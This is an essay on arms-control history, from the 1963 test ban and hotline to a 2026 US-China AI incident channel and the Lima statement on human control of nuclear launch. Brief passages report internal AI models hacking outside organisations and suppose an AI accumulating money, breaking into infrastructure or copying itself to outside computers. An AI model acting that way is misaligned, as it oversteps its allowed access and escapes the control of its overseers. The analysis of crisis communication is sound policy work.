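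Both superpowers sometimes broke the rule against spreading debris abroad, as their underground tests vented radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders. American officials privately identified Soviet "technical violations". But the two governments kept a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Neither wanted a strict reading of the rule, which would have put its own underground programme at risk.

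Any amendment to the treaty needed the consent of all three original parties, so each could veto an attempt to extend the ban to underground tests. When a conference met in January 1991 to consider such an amendment, the United States made clear that it would block the change.

The negotiators had to bargain over the right to withdraw. Rusk warned Harriman's team in Moscow that the Soviet draft would let a party cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). He called this a "totally illusory arrangement" and expected the Senate to reject it. The final version lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. Each state judges that for itself, so the clause does little to stop a state from leaving. But because leaving legally requires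 notice, a state that wants to conduct a banned test at once has to break the treaty openly.

The treaty has no end date, and the United States is still a party. In October 2025 President Trump suggested that the country might resume nuclear testing, and by December it was unclear what he meant to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Unless the United States withdrew from the treaty, it would have to conduct any new tests underground.

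### Why both sides could accept it

Neither side had to give up its position on inspection. The Soviets had said since 1956 that a country could detect tests from outside, without inspectors. The Americans had refused to accept a ban they could not check. A ban could satisfy both positions if it covered only tests in the air, in space and under water. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, said on 26 July that the treaty "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police".

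States police this with national technical means, their own instruments for checking a rival from outside its territory. An explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive particles, which aircraft can collect on filters far downwind. Sound from an underwater explosion travels great distances. Explosions far out in space were the hardest to detect in 1963. Kennedy said that the United States could build a system to watch for them, and the first American satellites designed to do so went up that October.

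The Joint Chiefs were less confident. Their secret assessment, the U.S. Department of State's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), estimated that the Soviets could probably get away with testing up to 20 kilotons from time to time at high altitude over remote parts of the southern hemisphere, kiloton-sized tests under water, and an occasional very large test in space. The Chiefs also thought that detecting a violation might not be enough, because the government would then have to convince allies and neutral countries with evidence that was rarely conclusive, and withdraw from a popular treaty. They pointed to the trouble Washington had just had in deciding what to do about signs of Soviet atmospheric tests in June 1963.

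Kennedy replied that cheating would bring little gain. A small test in deep space made no sense, he said, because the Soviets could do the same thing more easily, and legally, underground. Only a very large test would be worth hiding in space, and it would be extremely difficult to hide. This is a good argument, but it relies on the underground option as much as on the instruments. The superpowers stopped testing in the air, but their long record of compliance is a weaker test of verification than it first appears, because being able to test legally underground removed much of the temptation to cheat.

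Atmospheric testing was thus a separable activity, meaning one that a state can give up while continuing the contest it belongs to. Separability helps meet the rule for accepting a ban because it keeps the loss from undetected cheating small. It also gives a rival less reason to cheat, since the rival can get most of what it wants legally.

The ban could not be completely separated from the weapons competition. The Joint Chiefs listed work the United States would have to give up: tests of weapons between 10 and 100 megatons, studies of how an explosion's electromagnetic pulse affects missiles in hardened silos, tests of missile defences and of warheads meant to get past them, and training with battlefield nuclear weapons. They believed the Soviets probably already knew more than the Americans about several of these subjects. They judged the treaty "militarily disadvantageous" and said only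 "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. They also admitted that they could not say precisely how large the disadvantage was, and that the United States would begin with a lead in underground testing.

Underground testing proved more useful than many people had expected in 1963. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said that the tests since 1963 had made the difference between having the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles and having systems that "at best could be a fraction as effective". Walske was defending his own programme, but both missiles were among the most important American weapons of the following decades. The underground tests that the ban still allowed were good enough for developing such weapons.

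### The price in Washington

Kennedy could not get the treaty through the Senate if the Joint Chiefs testified against it. The Chiefs feared that it would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to let down its guard, and they asked for four commitments, known as the safeguards, in return for their support. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) gives their wording:

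- The United States would run "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programmes of underground tests to improve its weapons in every area of military significance. If the Soviets used underground tests to make progress, the Americans would be making progress too.
- It would maintain modern weapons laboratories with enough interesting work to attract and keep good scientists. Critics had warned that they would drift away during a ban.
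- It would keep the facilities and resources needed to resume atmospheric testing promptly, if national security required it or if the Soviets broke the treaty. This was the protection against a sudden Soviet breakout.
- It would improve its ability to detect violations and to follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Each safeguard dealt with a fear behind the adversary argument without requiring anyone to trust Moscow. The first three kept the loss from Soviet cheating or withdrawal small, and the fourth made cheating easier to catch. Together they committed the United States to spend money on the arms race as a condition of limiting it. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the problem at once. In a newspaper letter cited in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital*, he argued that the treaty would probably set back peace if the government carried out a vigorous underground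 programme.

Some safeguards lasted longer than others. In 1976 President Ford reduced the third to a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric tests, because staying ready was expensive and underground testing had made atmospheric tests less important. In 1993 Congress barred spending on that capability. The underground programme fared much better. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, the Joint Chiefs were still citing the safeguards in 1977 when they argued for continuing underground tests.

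Senate party leaders Mike Mansfield, a Democrat, and Everett Dirksen, a Republican, asked Kennedy to put his commitments in writing. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that covered the substance of the safeguards and went further. He wrote that the treaty would not limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons in war, and that the United States would keep forces able to destroy any aggressor even after a surprise attack. Dirksen announced he would vote for the treaty. The Press (1963) reported that Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and John Stennis, who led its subcommittee on military preparedness, remained opposed.

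A week before the Moscow talks began, Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found that more than seven in ten Americans would back an agreement. Leaving out underground tests also weakened some of the opposition in the Senate. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, Rusk told a White House meeting on 24 July that several senators had a "let-down feeling". They had been preparing to fight a full ban, and many of their arguments, which were about inspecting underground tests, no longer applied. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds majority it needed.

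Kennedy made modest claims for the treaty. In the July address he said that it was "not the millennium" and that it would not reduce stockpiles, stop the production of nuclear weapons, restrict their use in war or make the Communists give up their ambitions. In his message to the Senate on 8 August, he wrote that the treaty would "inhibit" the nuclear arms race without prohibiting it, and that it "does not halt American nuclear progress". He claimed that both sides would test less and poison the air less, and that the habit of agreeing might grow. He might have claimed more to a friendlier Senate, but the text of the treaty does not support a larger claim.

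### China, France and the uses of a treaty

Both superpowers hoped the treaty would also restrain countries outside the negotiations. The Soviets feared a West German bomb, and as early as 1958 American officials thought Moscow saw a test ban as a way to discourage new nuclear powers without giving up much. Kennedy worried most about China, which had been working towards a bomb since the mid-1950s.

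Some of the American ideas went beyond diplomacy. In January 1963 Harriman wrote to Kennedy that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development". That spring the Joint Chiefs studied how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a test ban, with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. They concluded that joint American and Soviet measures would work best. The documents collected in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) also show that Dobrynin would not discuss the subject when Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised it over lunch in May. Senior officials were even interested in arranging with Moscow an "accidental" bombing of Chinese facilities, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities*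 (2014).

By then the Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly over nuclear war and the leadership of world communism, so this was a promising moment for Moscow and Washington to unite against a common enemy. But when Harriman asked about China on 15 July, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where the Chinese were, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. He said that exploding a bomb was one thing and producing weapons was another. Later that month he told Harriman that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons.

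Khrushchev may still have wanted the treaty as a way to put pressure on China. Harriman suggested in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, of 18 July, that Khrushchev meant to collect as many signatures as possible and leave China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate" on a subject that mattered greatly to poorer countries. Harriman called the theory too vague to guide the negotiations, though some evidence supported it. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, had told him that all 130 countries should sign, to put extreme pressure on China. A few days after the telegram, the wife of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American ambassador that the treaty was necessary so that when China tested a bomb "we will have a basis on which to call them to account".

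China understood that the treaty left the arms race in place. On 31 July Beijing proposed a conference of all heads of government to prohibit nuclear weapons completely. On 7 August its ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, told his American counterpart that the treaty was a "dirty fraud" that let the nuclear powers consolidate their monopoly, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). He said that it left underground tests legal and that even Kennedy could not deny it allowed the nuclear race to go on. China had an obvious interest in saying so, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had both said much the same about the arms race. The ban also affected countries unequally, because the superpowers had already carried out hundreds of atmospheric tests while China had not carried out its first, and testing underground was more expensive.

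France also refused to sign, having insisted for years that it would test until the other powers disarmed. Kennedy tried to win over President Charles de Gaulle with a letter that hinted at American nuclear help, but de Gaulle still refused. China set off its first bomb, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964. Both countries went on testing in the air for years.

The treaty, then, failed to stop China, which could decline to sign, and it gave the superpowers no new way to force China to comply. Khrushchev would not join in anything stronger, and in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack. The treaty did isolate Beijing to some extent, since more than a hundred countries signed, and it made a first test politically damaging. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but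 helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive.

Historians disagree about how central China was to American policy. Some see the treaty as part of an American attempt to drive the Soviet Union and China further apart. Wang (2020), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that Kennedy's officials were more interested in exploiting the quarrel than in making it worse, because they hoped Moscow still had enough influence to restrain China. Either way, each superpower had a reason to sign that did not depend on its opinion of the other. Two rivals can therefore share an interest in restraining a third country, even if their agreement turns out to do so poorly.

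China's refusal to sign did not stop the superpowers either. An American opponent of the treaty could have argued that the United States must not stop testing because China would not. An earlier *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that Kennedy's team had already decided not to withdraw just because China announced that it would not sign. China was years behind, and the superpowers were going to keep improving their weapons underground, so China could not overtake them with a few tests in the air.

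### Which premises the treaty met

The first premise, that the rival will not agree to stop, turned out to be wrong about atmospheric testing, though the treaty came only after three refusals and a large Soviet test series. Moscow never accepted the Americans' terms for a ban on all testing.

The treaty dealt most directly with the second premise, that the rival will cheat undetected. It banned tests in environments chosen largely because each side could monitor them from outside. It did not ban underground tests, where the Americans thought they could not catch cheating, so in that case the negotiators in effect accepted the premise and worked around it.

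Nobody tested the third premise, that a rival which continues alone will gain a decisive advantage. Kennedy argued that no Soviet cheating under the treaty could overcome the American ability to retaliate, and he was probably right. But the safeguards ensured that the United States would not stop while the Soviet Union continued, and both countries continued to compete.

Kennedy did challenge the fourth premise, that falling behind is worse than the danger of continuing, when he said that an unlimited arms race was the greater risk. But because underground testing and laboratory work were continuing, a senator could vote for the treaty while still believing that nothing could be worse than falling behind the Soviet Union.

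## Crisis links: the 1963 hotline and the 2026 AI incident channel

Washington and Moscow gave up even less for the hotline than for the test ban. The hotline was a crisis link, like the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Earlier links, including two between Washington and Beijing, have a mixed record. Governments have used them to calm crises and to make threats, and have sometimes left them unanswered.

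### The letters of October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated through ordinary diplomatic channels. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, relied on a messenger to carry his reports to the Western Union telegraph office. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes Dobrynin recalling that the embassy staff "could only pray" that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

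On 26 October Khrushchev wrote that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The letter took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. By the next morning Radio Moscow was broadcasting a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy and his advisers making decisions based on guesses about what Moscow wanted. Khrushchev accepted terms on 28 October and had his answer read out on the radio, which was quicker than sending a cable.

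The confusion was not entirely harmful. Kennedy publicly answered the first letter and dealt with Turkey in secret, which he might have found harder if Khrushchev had been waiting for a reply on an instant link. Miller argues more generally that speed and clarity can be unhelpful, because ambiguity can let a leader back down without losing face. But both governments concluded that the delays had been dangerous.

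A direct link had been suggested in 1958 but not adopted. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed one to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee, in a working paper on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. American officials argued that a government can easily mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate attack, and that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response." A fast link would let the other side explain. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963, and on 20 June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. Miller calls the memorandum, which did not limit any weapons, their first bilateral arms control agreement.

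### How the hotline worked

The 1963 hotline sent typed text between the two capitals over a pair of teletype connections. It carried no voices, although Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the AI incident channel to a Cold War "red telephone". Writing gave translators time to work and left a record that officials could study, whereas a leader on the telephone might mishear or answer too quickly.

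The main cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, served as a backup and let the operators coordinate their work. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and the receiving government translated. Each government encrypted its messages and delivered the decoding tapes to the other through its embassy. The encryption method was secure and widely known, so neither country had to reveal its more secret ciphers.

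The link went into service on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing. The first American test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains every letter of the alphabet. From then on, operators tested the line every hour with harmless material such as extracts from literature and encyclopaedias. The tests showed that the equipment worked and that somebody was on duty at both ends.

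Each government also agreed to keep its own end running and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to reply. The memorandum set up the link "for use in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency.

### First use in a crisis

On 5 June 1967 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported the Arab states, but neither wanted its friends to drag it into a fight with the other. That morning the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first of some twenty hotline messages that the two sides exchanged during the war. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and McNamara later recalled that he had to have the line extended to the White House.

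On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from a carrier in the Mediterranean. The hotline was then used as the 1962 working paper had envisaged. President Johnson told Kosygin over it that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Without that message, the Soviets might have taken the flight for the start of American intervention.

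Two days later the exchange was much less calming. Johnson had passed on word that Israel was ending its military action in Syria, and Kosygin replied that this was "not borne out." He threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe." Johnson decided he had to look tough and ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased, partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made things worse at this moment.

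Later leaders used it in the same way. Henry Kissinger wrote that during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, he and a colleague drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The faster channel did not make the superpowers any more conciliatory, but these messages had some value because they let Washington show Moscow quickly and directly how seriously it took a crisis.

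### Upgrades

On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite connections, which came into use in January 1978. They agreed in 1984 to add facsimile machines, which had replaced the teletypes by 1986. E-mail followed on 1 January 2008, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The most useful change may have been to the rules for using the hotline. Eight years after installing it, the superpowers negotiated an accidents agreement alongside the satellite agreement. The accidents agreement specified some of the circumstances in which they would use the hotline, and it covered notice of military activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand.

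Some doubts remained about whether the link would work when the two governments most needed it. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued that leaders would also have to communicate during a war, to keep it limited or end it. In 1983 a Harvard group warned that the hotline might survive only a very limited nuclear exchange, and Desmond Ball, an expert on nuclear command, reached a similar conclusion in 1991. Similarly, if an AI model were breaking into computer networks, officials might not be able to rely on an electronic link or be sure that its messages were genuine.

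### Beijing's unanswered calls

The United States and China have had a link between their leaders since 1998 and a telephone line between their defence establishments since 2008. Governments classify most crisis communications, so the public record is limited and may make the lines look less useful than they are.

In the autumn of 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. In one reported success for the defence line, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart. According to Ruhl, Milley allegedly promised that if the United States were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time." When the story came out in 2021, Trump said that such a call, if it had happened, was treason. Officials who reassure a rival can face political attacks at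 home, which is a reason to settle in advance who has the authority to call.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. The Chinese defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation, but the purpose of a crisis line is to let people talk when the atmosphere is bad.

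Analysts suggest several reasons for this reluctance. One is that Chinese officers may be unable to say anything to a foreign government until the Party leadership has settled its position, which it may not have done in a sudden crisis. If this is the main reason, silence in the first hours is not a sign of hostility, but a link that depends on a quick answer will still fail.

Another explanation is that Beijing withholds contact to show displeasure. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It also stopped answering a line to Taipei, set up in 2015, after a government it distrusted took office there in 2016. These cases support the explanation because the silence lasted far longer than a wait for instructions would.

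Some Chinese strategists also object that crisis links make risky American behaviour safer. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace. On this view, a hotline makes it easier for the United States to keep sending ships and aircraft there. The objection applies less directly to AI, since American companies train their models far from China. But Beijing could still see an incident channel as a way for Washington to make its race for better models look responsible.

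China does not object to setting up such links. In addition to the line to Taipei, Miller lists Chinese hotlines with Russia (1998), South Korea (2008), India (2010), Vietnam (2012) and Japan (2018). China's agreement to a new one is therefore weak evidence that its attitude to the United States has changed.

### One sentence on AI incidents

Ruhl, who manages a charitable fund on global catastrophic risks, proposed an AI hotline in June 2024 and gave two examples of when the governments might need it. In the first, an American autonomous military system malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and Washington wants to tell Beijing that whatever the system does next is unintended. In the second, Beijing learns that an AI system from a third country is accumulating money and trying to get into critical infrastructure, which leaves the two powers only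 minutes to respond together.

Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. According to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The experts they cited saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Leaving out chips probably helped, since Beijing could accept the proposal without appearing to accept the export controls.

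Both governments had announced the channel within a week. The American fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describes "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The Chinese foreign ministry's list uses the same phrase, with "AI" in place of "SI".

This difference in wording could matter more for the channel than for the AI Dialogue. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but the term usually means a system far more capable than people. An American official who took it literally might not report a serious mistake by an ordinary chatbot, while a Chinese official reading "AI incidents" would expect a warning. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, published on 12 November, the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence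 models. If that is right, Ruhl's example of a dangerous system from a third country might fall outside it.

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency either, but this did little harm because leaders would recognise a nuclear crisis. An AI incident may be much less visible. OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside organisations, knew about the incidents before the public did. It is unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about a similar case, or whether it would matter if the victim were Chinese.

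Staffing the channel is also harder than it was in 1963, when soldiers and officials controlled nuclear weapons and could pass a warning up to the president. Private companies build the leading AI models, so a useful American link needs a rule that makes them report quickly to whoever runs it, and that person needs enough technical knowledge to explain the problem. The governments have also not said whether the side that receives an alert must do anything in response, such as acknowledge it, share technical information or shut down an affected system.

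| | 1963 hotline | 2026 AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed memorandum with a technical annex | One sentence in each government's list |
| Equipment | Teletype cable with a radio backup | Not announced |
| Who receives a message | Head of government | Not announced |
| When to use it | "Emergency"; some cases specified in 1971 | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
| Duty to reply | None | None announced |

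The governments may be filling these gaps in private. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a plan for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Two days later the outlet reported that the channel was under development. By early December, ten weeks after Xi's visit, neither government had announced that the channel was working. The 1963 hotline went into service in the same amount of time, even though its engineers had to connect a cable across northern Europe.

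### The Chinese ship

On 18 September, two days before Bessent made his proposal, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). In the spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

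The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were going to board it, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials then discovered that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source said the intelligence was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war."

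The account depends on four anonymous sources, and CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The claim about starting a war is one person's judgement, and China might have answered a boarding with a protest. But it is plausible that a chatbot made a mistake and the military began planning an operation based on it. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, says the Pentagon is pushing AI into almost every part of its work while its offices use different tools and safety standards.

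Neither government appears to have linked the ship to the channel. The sentence that creates the channel mentions no particular event in either version, and Bessent was already discussing AI guardrails with Beijing in May. The timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

It is also unclear whether the channel would have covered the case. A chatbot misreading a cargo list is hardly an incident involving a superintelligent model, although the consequences could have been grave. The Chinese list separately records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and a mistaken boarding might fall under that memorandum instead. AI accidents in military operations could then go unhandled because the staff of each link expected the other to deal with them.

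A call would not necessarily have prevented the operation either, because the Americans might not have believed Beijing's answer about the cargo. Officials stopped the operation by checking their own intelligence. A link would have been more useful if they had found the error too late. Washington could then have told Beijing at once that its forces had acted on a false report, much as Johnson explained the flight towards the *Liberty*. Beijing might not have believed this, but it would have had an explanation before choosing how to respond.

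### Whether a link is evidence of restraint

Under the rule for accepting a ban, a crisis link is easy to agree to. The loss from cheating, *L*, is close to zero because a rival that ignores the link gains no weapon and no better model. Even a small benefit therefore makes the link worthwhile, however untrustworthy the rival is. For the same reason, a rival's willingness to sign is very weak evidence of its intentions.

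Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China would accept a real limit on frontier development. She also thinks China would be 90 per cent likely to join the channel whether it was willing to accept such a limit or determined to race. After China joins, she should still put the chance that it would accept a limit at 20 per cent.

She could learn more from how China behaves on the line. Suppose she thinks that in a tense incident a willing China would have an 80 per cent chance of answering promptly, and an unwilling one 40 per cent. If Beijing answers promptly, her estimate that China is willing should rise from 20 per cent to one in three. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. These figures are invented, and a sceptic would dispute the gap between 80 and 40, because a government that meant to race as fast as it could might expect more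 accidents and so be especially keen to answer. If a willing and an unwilling China were equally likely to answer promptly, a prompt answer would leave her estimate at 20 per cent.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for the channel in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Ruhl also thinks Beijing's record of ignoring calls is a reason to put more effort into hotlines, so that the two countries build the shared culture of crisis communication that Washington and Moscow developed after the Cuban missile crisis. Regular tests would give officials familiar contacts to rely on and quickly show if nobody was answering. To agree on a list of incidents, the governments would have to decide which kinds of AI behaviour are dangerous, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. They would need much the same terms to write any limit on frontier AI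 development.

These are good reasons to want the channel, but they mostly concern the ability to cooperate. Two governments could agree on exactly what counts as a loss of control and still both refuse to slow down. Miller sees the hotline as a sign that the superpowers recognized a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe, and this seems right. But supporters of the adversary argument can accept that Beijing fears an accidental war and still expect it to train the strongest models it can.

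An honest report through the channel would be better evidence, because it would be risky to send. A government that told its rival about a model escaping control would reveal a weakness, and perhaps also how capable the model was. It might expect its rival to publicise the failure or use it to demand restrictions. These risks could deter both governments from using the channel even if they want it to work. Ruhl suggested going further by notifying the other country of major training runs, as the superpowers did with some missile launches. This would tell a competitor when to expect a stronger model, and neither government has publicly offered to do it.

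## Human control of nuclear launch: the Lima statement and what it covers

The Lima statement concerns what governments themselves may do, whereas the hotline and the AI incident channel help them talk when something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had made such a statement. It took more than a year to negotiate, although it looks like the easiest agreement the two countries could have reached, since hardly anyone argues for letting a machine start a nuclear war. Its wording leaves out most of the ways AI could help cause a nuclear war.

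### From unofficial talks to one sentence

Experts outside government discussed the subject first, in talks on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. These were Track II talks, in which participants do not speak for their governments. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of these talks with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement. Brookings is praising its own project, but the claim is plausible because unofficial experts can try out wording that diplomats cannot yet propose.

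In November 2023, before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge, and Biden announced only that experts from the two countries would discuss the risks of AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*. Diplomats and experts held that discussion in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the talks produced no significant results, though the two sides identified dangers that needed more work.

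Sullivan gives two reasons why it took more than a year to agree on one simple sentence. Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing to it, Beijing would show that it differed from Moscow.

Other events support Sullivan's claim that the agreement was hard to reach, though he has an obvious interest in making it look difficult. In February 2023 the State Department published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. American officials later removed the promise because, one of them explained, they did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for countries that might endorse the rest. At Sullivan's press briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to join an agreement reached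 in Seoul against the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan answered, according to the White House transcript, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

In the American readout, Biden and Xi affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The official Chinese summary made the same point, whereas the two governments' accounts of "strategic stability" in May 2026 differed. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly took note of the affirmation as one made by both countries. Neither account is binding. The leaders affirmed a need but did not promise any particular action, and either government could drop the commitment without notice.

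The sentence on human control does not mention AI, although the sentences on either side of it in the White House readout are about AI. In the next sentence, which covers the armed forces more widely, the leaders stressed the need to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". This wording leaves each government to judge whether its own conduct is prudent.

### What "human control" means

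The Lima statement covers only the decision to fire a nuclear weapon, which comes in the middle of a long process. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, officers and software interpret the data, and advisers tell the leader what is happening and what the options are. After the leader decides, a communications network carries the order to the crews. Specialists call this whole system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

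Read literally, the Lima statement amounts to a rule that no state should fire a nuclear weapon unless a person with the authority to order it chooses to do so in the circumstances at the time, and could have refused. It does not restrict what that person may decide. A president who ordered a surprise nuclear attack on a non-nuclear country after five minutes' thought would comply with it.

The rule also has a weaker version, which requires only that the person can refuse, and a stronger one, which requires that the person also has the time and independent information to judge whether to refuse. Neither government's summary shows which version the leaders meant.

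American policy already covered more than the Lima statement. On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the summit, Biden's National Security Council issued a framework for government use of AI. It forbids agencies to use AI to take people out of "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). "Informing" covers the warning and advice that come before the decision, and "executing" covers what follows it, while the sentence that China accepted includes neither.

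### AI that sorts warning data

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real American attack would be much larger, and he did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from unusual cloud formations.

The Lima statement permits an AI system to do the work of that warning system, since the AI would only report what it detected and a person would still decide. Some AI already does this kind of work. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five long-established nuclear powers, notes that their command systems already include older AI techniques. It describes the possible use of today's deep learning models as a much larger problem.

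Having a person at the end of the process may not be enough, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that on any day of a severe crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The warning system never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 such days it would sound about eleven alarms, and only one would be real. A leader who always trusted the system would still have complete formal control of the decision, but would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Petrov did better because he knew something about American strategy that the sensors did not measure. A person makes the system safer only by having such knowledge, or the time to look for it.

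Better AI could reduce false alarms, and Brookings accepts that a good system might sometimes recommend restraint. But as software does more of the interpretation, the people in charge may have fewer ways to check it. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that AI was spreading into early warning and reconnaissance and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

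### AI that advises a president with minutes to decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that leaders have roughly 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response. New boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten minutes. A president with six minutes left might pick the top option from an AI system's ranked list of three possible strikes.

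The Lima statement permits the advice. It is unclear whether the president has kept "control", because that depends on which version of the rule the leaders had in mind. He could have refused, so he meets the weaker version, but he fails the stronger one because he had no time to question the ranking and no way to find an option that was not on the list.

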